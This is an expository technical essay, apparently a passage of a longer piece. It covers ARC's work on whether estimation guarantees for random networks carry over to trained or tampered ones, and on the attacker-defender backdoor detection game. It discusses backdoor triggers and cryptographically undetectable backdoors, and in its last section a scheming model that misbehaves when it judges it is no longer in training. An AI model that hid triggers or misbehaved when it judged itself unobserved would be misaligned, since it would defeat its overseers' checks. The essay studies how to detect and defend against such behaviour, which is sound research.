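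An added component can also be too weak to appear as an outlier. By a standard result about random matrices, a rank-one addition to the example layer raises the largest singular value above the edge only if its strength is more than about 0.71. An addition of strength 0.5 therefore produces no outlier, but it can still have a large effect on the output. The random weights turn a typical input of length 1 into an output of length about 0.5, so for an input in the component's direction, the component contributes about as much to the output as all the random weights combined. If only a rare trigger produces inputs in that direction, ordinary tests would miss the component too.

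An outlier singular value can also be a false alarm. Rescaling one ReLU neuron by a factor of 100 creates a singular value of about 100 in the example layer without changing the network's function. A defender who finds an outlier therefore still has to work out which inputs activate it and what the later layers do with the result.

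## Whether a guarantee for random networks carries over to trained, selected or tampered ones

ARC's theorem about wide random networks assumes that every weight is an independent Gaussian draw. Developers deploy trained networks, which they may have chosen from several candidates and whose weights someone else may have edited. To use the theorem, a defender has to carry its guarantee over from random Gaussian networks to the distribution that the deployed networks come from.

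### The density-ratio bound

Let P be the distribution of networks that a proof assumes, and Q the distribution that a developer's networks actually follow. The simplest transfer argument has three premises:

1. On networks drawn from P, the method fails with probability at most δ.
2. The deployed network is a random draw from Q.
3. No outcome is more than C times as probable under Q as under P.

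The set of networks on which the method fails therefore has at most C times as much probability under Q as under P, so the method fails on the deployed network with probability at most Cδ. Average errors grow by at most the same factor, so a mean squared error of e under P becomes at most Ce under Q.

If δ is one in a million and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a thousand. If C is a million, the bound is 1, which is useless. The method might still work well, because Q may favour networks that the method handles correctly, but the bound would be no evidence of that.

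The third premise can have exceptions. If the networks that violate it have total probability η under Q, the bound becomes Cδ + η.

### Picking one network from several runs

The argument works well when a developer trains k networks with one recipe and deploys one of them. Here P is the trained-weight distribution and Q is the distribution of the chosen network. The chosen network can be bad only if at least one of the k networks is bad, which has probability at most kδ. So C is at most k, however the developer chooses. The runs don't have to be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

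If the developer trains k networks independently and keeps the one with the highest score, the probability of ending up with a given network is multiplied by exactly kF^(k−1), where F is the probability that a single run scores lower than that network. With ten runs, the networks with the best scores become almost ten times as likely, and a network with the median score becomes about a fiftieth as likely. Selection therefore raises the failure rate only if failures are more common among high-scoring networks.

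The values of C for successive rounds of selection multiply, so choosing the best of ten pretraining runs and then the best of eight fine-tuned copies gives a C of at most 80. Retraining until a network passes a test gives a C of one divided by the pass rate, or 20 if 5% of networks pass.

For some methods, selection raises the error less than the factor of k suggests. If an estimator's errors follow a Gaussian distribution across networks with standard deviation σ, the largest of k errors is on average at most σ√(2 log k), which is 3.7σ for a thousand networks and 6.4σ for a billion. An adversary who could pick the worst of all 2^b settings of b bits would raise the squared error by a factor of at most about 1.4b. A sampler's squared error is inversely proportional to the computation it uses, so running it about b times as long would compensate. The version of ARC's principle that covers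 every weight setting would allow the same extra factor to an estimator that has to verify its explanation.

### From initial weights to trained weights

Training changes the distribution far more than selection does. In the two-weight model, suppose the initial weights are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training stops when the error has shrunk a thousandfold. In the direction that the data constrain, the trained weights have a standard deviation of 0.001 and a mean close to √5. The new density peaks a thousand times higher than the old one, at a point where the old density was 8% of its peak, so C is about 12,000. A model with a hundred separate constraints of this kind would have a C of about 10^408. If training continues until the fit is perfect, no finite C exists, because the initial distribution gives the line of perfect fits probability zero.

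Image classifiers have the same problem even with tiny training sets. If random weights label 32 images in two classes no better than coin flips, they get every label right about once in four billion draws, while training does so almost every time. C is then at least about four billion. Wu and colleagues prove an error of roughly one in 17 million for third-order cumulant propagation at width 256, ignoring constants. Multiplying this by C gives a bound of about 256 on the mean squared error. The network's output has a variance of about 1, so guessing zero would have a better guarantee.

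For a language model, the best available figure is the local volume of Pythia 31M. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random initial weights land in the neighbourhood of the trained model with probability 10^(−360,000,000). If training ends in that neighbourhood with probability r, C is at least r × 10^360,000,000. Nobody has measured r, and other seeds presumably end in other neighbourhoods. But C can be small only if r is almost as tiny as the volume. Training would then be about as unlikely as random initialization to land in any given neighbourhood of this kind, which is hard to believe because training reliably reaches a low loss.

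Reordered copies of the network do not help much. Adding all of them to the neighbourhood multiplies its probability by the same number under both distributions, so the ratio stays the same. The copies matter only if r is the probability of ending near any one of them. Their volumes must then be added, but the exponent would barely change.

A more serious concern is that the volume may be underestimated. Scherlis and Belrose calculate that if the logarithms of their estimates followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the true volume would exceed a typical one of these by σ²/2. With a σ of about 41,000, or 18,000 orders of magnitude, this correction would cancel the entire 360 million. The normal formula can't hold that far into the tail, since it would make a trained language model a likely result of random initialization. Still, the calculation shows that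 the samples alone can't rule out a much larger volume. The transfer argument would work only if the exponent fell from 360 million to single digits.

A useful transfer therefore needs a different starting distribution, or an estimator that takes account of what training has done.

### Correlations that training creates

Cumulant propagation tracks only the lowest-order departures from a Gaussian distribution, which is enough for a wide random network. ARC explains that specific higher-order departures can become much more important in a trained network.

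The difficulty can arise with just three neurons. Let their outputs be X, Y and Z, where X and Y are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and Z is their product. Any two of the three are independent, so their means and covariances are the same as for three independent coin flips. But all three are 1 a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth for independent flips. If a later neuron fires only when every neuron in ten independent groups like this one is 1, a method that tracks only means and covariances gives a probability about a thousand times too small.

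Third-order cumulants would reveal this pattern, but four neurons can have a similar pattern that appears only at fourth order, and so on. Tracking every cumulant soon becomes impractical, since a layer of 256 neurons has about 175 million fourth-order cumulants between distinct neurons. Training may have made only a handful of them important, so the estimator needs a way to identify those.

### Advice gathered during training

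ARC proposes to fix this by giving the estimator advice about which correlations to track. A separate algorithm would update the advice after each gradient step, as training builds new structure into the weights. ARC has no such algorithm for networks in general, but it has worked on a case where only part of the network is trained.

The network in that case has one very wide hidden layer, with random first-layer weights and arbitrary second-layer weights. ARC wants an estimator that works for every choice of second layer, on average over random first layers. Its guarantee would be worst-case over the trained second layer and average-case over the first, so it would need no density ratio for the second layer. Ordinary cumulant propagation is not expected to work here, because some choices of second layer can make high-order cumulants the largest ones.

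ARC instead approximates the network's output, before the final activation, with a polynomial in the inputs. An infinite sum over combinations of the polynomial's coefficients gives the cumulants of the output. When the hidden layer is wide enough for the required accuracy, the coefficients fit into the advice, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside SGD. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, an algorithm also has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC reported substantial progress in 2025 but no full solution.

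Even a full solution would not fully apply to real networks. In the first version of the problem, the first layer is drawn independently of the second, whereas training fits the second layer to a particular first layer. Ordinary training also changes both layers.

The Alignment Research Center's research published in 2026 still focuses on random objects. It includes the contest on random MLPs and a general method for estimating averages of random products.

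### Looking for a distribution in which the weights are typical

Another proposal is to find a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like an ordinary draw. The aim, according to ARC's 2026 overview of its research, is to turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. The distribution would have to be simple enough to describe briefly and to analyse.

This might work because an exceptional network has a shorter description than a typical one. If an estimator fails on only one in a million draws from the structured distribution, someone could describe a failing network by its position in the list of failures, which takes about 20 bits fewer than describing an arbitrary draw. Describing the list adds a fixed number of bits. If the weights have no description as short as this total, the estimator does not fail on them.

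This shorter description may be useless in practice, because rebuilding the weights from their position in the list could require checking an astronomical number of networks. ARC therefore asks for an efficient compression, which is a shorter program that rebuilds the weights quickly. It hopes that any structure that makes an estimator inaccurate also allows such a compression, but says it is unclear whether an algorithm could find the compression as fast as training finds the weights.

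One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, give a reason for doubt. Suppose a network computes a one-way function of its own weights, and the result starts with a hundred zeros. Random weights would do this about once in 10^30 draws, so these weights are very unusual, and the network's behaviour may depend on the zeros. But using this pattern to shorten the description of the weights would require finding weights that produce the zeros, which is hard by assumption. This case led ARC to suggest compressing the function's output instead of the weights.

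A short description can also take too long to use. AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, had no training set, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed specify it completely. But rebuilding the network from them means repeating all of its training. ARC tentatively proposes supplying a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run.

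Even with a good format for descriptions, it isn't clear what they should explain. A language model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" because that completion appeared in its training text, and nothing inside the network explains the fact any further. The explaining algorithm has to take such facts as given. If it also took the model's good behaviour in tests as given, it would miss the behaviour that worries a defender.

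An algorithm can also fail by trying to explain too much. A model might have learned the times of the tides and the phases of the moon but no theory that connects them. An algorithm that kept searching for the connection could use up all its compute on science the model never learned. Small networks trained on exactly defined tasks, such as comparing numbers, don't raise this problem, so success on them wouldn't show that an algorithm can handle it.

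The plan also needs access to training from the start, which a developer cannot get when fine-tuning an old base model without records of how it was made. The overview says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and it calls continued failure to find good toy examples "a huge red flag".

### A game between an attacker and a defender

If someone has tampered with the weights, there may be no distribution Q to compare with P. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. The paper treats the trigger as random instead of the weights.

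Their game uses a class of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all the functions that one network architecture can compute. It has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a second function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
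4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender sees a complete description of the function and can run it on as many random inputs as time allows. A class is defendable with 99% confidence if some defender strategy wins at least 99% of the time against every attacker. The defender only has to recognize the trigger when it arrives, which is easier than deciding in advance whether a model has a backdoor.

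The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and use either one as the original, and the defender could not tell which one had been altered.

It also matters that the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Consider the class of functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, they could pick an f that answers 1 on the trigger and an f* that answers 1 somewhere else. The defender would then almost always see a function that answers 0 on the given input, whether it was f or f*, and could only guess. Under the actual rules, f almost always answers 0 on the random trigger, so the attacker has to pick the f* that answers 1 on it. A function in this class almost never answers 1 on a random input, so the defender can easily detect the trigger.

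### Why rare triggers are easier to defend against

With unlimited computing time, whether defence is possible depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers, and for neural networks it is roughly comparable to the number of weights. Christiano and colleagues prove that some defence strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε. They also prove that if (d − 1)ε ≤ 1, no strategy can guarantee a higher probability than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2.

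If d is one billion, the defender can therefore reach 99% confidence when the two functions differ on fewer than about one input in 1.5 trillion. If they may differ on one input in a billion, the defender can do no better than guess. Rarer differences help the defender because they leave the attacker fewer functions to choose from.

The defender wins by training several new models on the answers of the function received and taking a majority vote on the suspicious input. If the vote disagrees with the function, the defender flags the input. Each new model is trained on about 1/(5ε) examples, so there is at least a four in five chance that none of them is an input on which f and f* differ. In that case, the model is trained on the same answers the original function would have given. In the example with a billion-dimensional class, each model would need about 300 billion examples, and the learning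 method used in the proof takes exponential time.

A second strategy uses a density ratio that stays small. The defender starts with some prior distribution P over functions and draws a function h with probability proportional to

P(h) e^(−m|h − f′|),

where f′ is the function received and |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs on which the two differ. If h disagrees with f′ on the given input, the defender raises the alarm. A large m keeps h close to f′.

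Replacing f with f* changes the probability of any h by a factor of at most e^(2mε). With m = 1/ε, this is e², or about 7.4. If the defender could draw h from around the original f, h would be wrong on the random trigger only as often as it is wrong on average. Drawing h from around f* instead makes an error on the trigger at most 7.4 times as likely, even though the attacker chose f* after seeing the trigger.

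This strategy also tolerates a poor prior. Suppose the original function comes from a training recipe, and no function is more than C times as probable under the recipe as under P. A lemma in the proof bounds the average error of h by the average of (1/m) log(1/p) over draws of m random inputs, where p is the prior probability of agreeing with f on all m inputs. A mismatch of C lowers p by at most a factor of C, so it adds at most about 7.4ε log C to the bound on the failure probability, whereas the transfer argument would multiply the bound by C.

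If C were 10^360,000,000, its natural logarithm would be only about 830 million. With ε at one in a trillion, the mismatch would add only 0.6 percentage points to the bound. The initialization distribution could therefore be a workable prior for this game, although it is useless for carrying over an average-case guarantee directly. However, drawing h correctly is infeasible for a large network. Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating it by adding Gaussian noise to the given weights, but they have no proof that this would be accurate enough.

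### Defences that run in a reasonable time

If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm for the majority vote, so the class is efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues prove that defence can also take much less computation than learning. Their proof is for decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and end at a leaf that gives the answer.

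With uniformly random inputs, each new question on a path halves the share of inputs that continue along it. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 1% of inputs end at leaves that each receive no more than one input in 100,000. If the attacker may change the answers on fewer than one input in ten billion, the original and altered trees can't both send the trigger to a more common leaf, because they would then disagree on too many inputs. The original tree probably sends a random trigger to a common leaf, in which case the altered tree must send it to a rare one. Reaching a rare leaf takes many questions, so the defender can check an input by running the tree once and counting them.

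Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. Similar checks can fail on other kinds of function. They describe a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input, although each of its gates receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so looking for unusual activity at individual gates would miss the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that is almost never active, so a defence might have to simplify the function first.

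Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can build networks with backdoors that no efficient detector can recognize, so there is no general efficient defence for classes as expressive as neural networks.

### Whether ordinary training could produce undetectable behaviour

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as these deliberately built networks. They think a trained network could much more plausibly be obfuscated in a looser sense, with workings too tangled to understand with available methods. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that most trained networks remain largely opaque to researchers. This is evidence about present methods, and better ones might work on the same networks.

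The link between learning and defence gives some reason for optimism, because training is an efficient learning algorithm and any function it finds is therefore learnable in at least one sense. But the theorem requires a learner that succeeds on every function in the class, for any distribution of inputs. Ordinary retraining also produces networks that disagree with each other. In Jordan's experiments, two image classifiers trained from different seeds disagreed on about 5% of test images. A defender who flagged every such disagreement would have far too many false alarms to notice a rare trigger.

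Failing to find an undetectable behaviour in trained networks would be weak evidence that none exists, because researchers would fail to find one whether or not it existed. Stronger evidence would require understanding what training can and can't produce, and the theorems about implicit bias are too limited to show this.

The random trigger is also a poor model of scheming, which the Alignment Research Center calls deceptive alignment, because a scheming model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about whether it was still in training. New models trained on its answers might learn to scheme for the same reasons it did, in which case a majority vote among them would not detect the scheming. Sampling functions near the given one could also fail if simple schemers are more common than simple honest models. A mechanistic defence might do better by detecting the reasoning itself, which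 would be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs.

Unlike the defender in the game, a developer has access to the training process. In the cryptographic case, a defender who knew the secret information used to build the network could easily recognize the trigger. Checkpoints, gradients and training data might similarly help a developer recognize a trigger in a trained model. The Alignment Research Center suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation, but it has not proved that this would make efficient defence possible.
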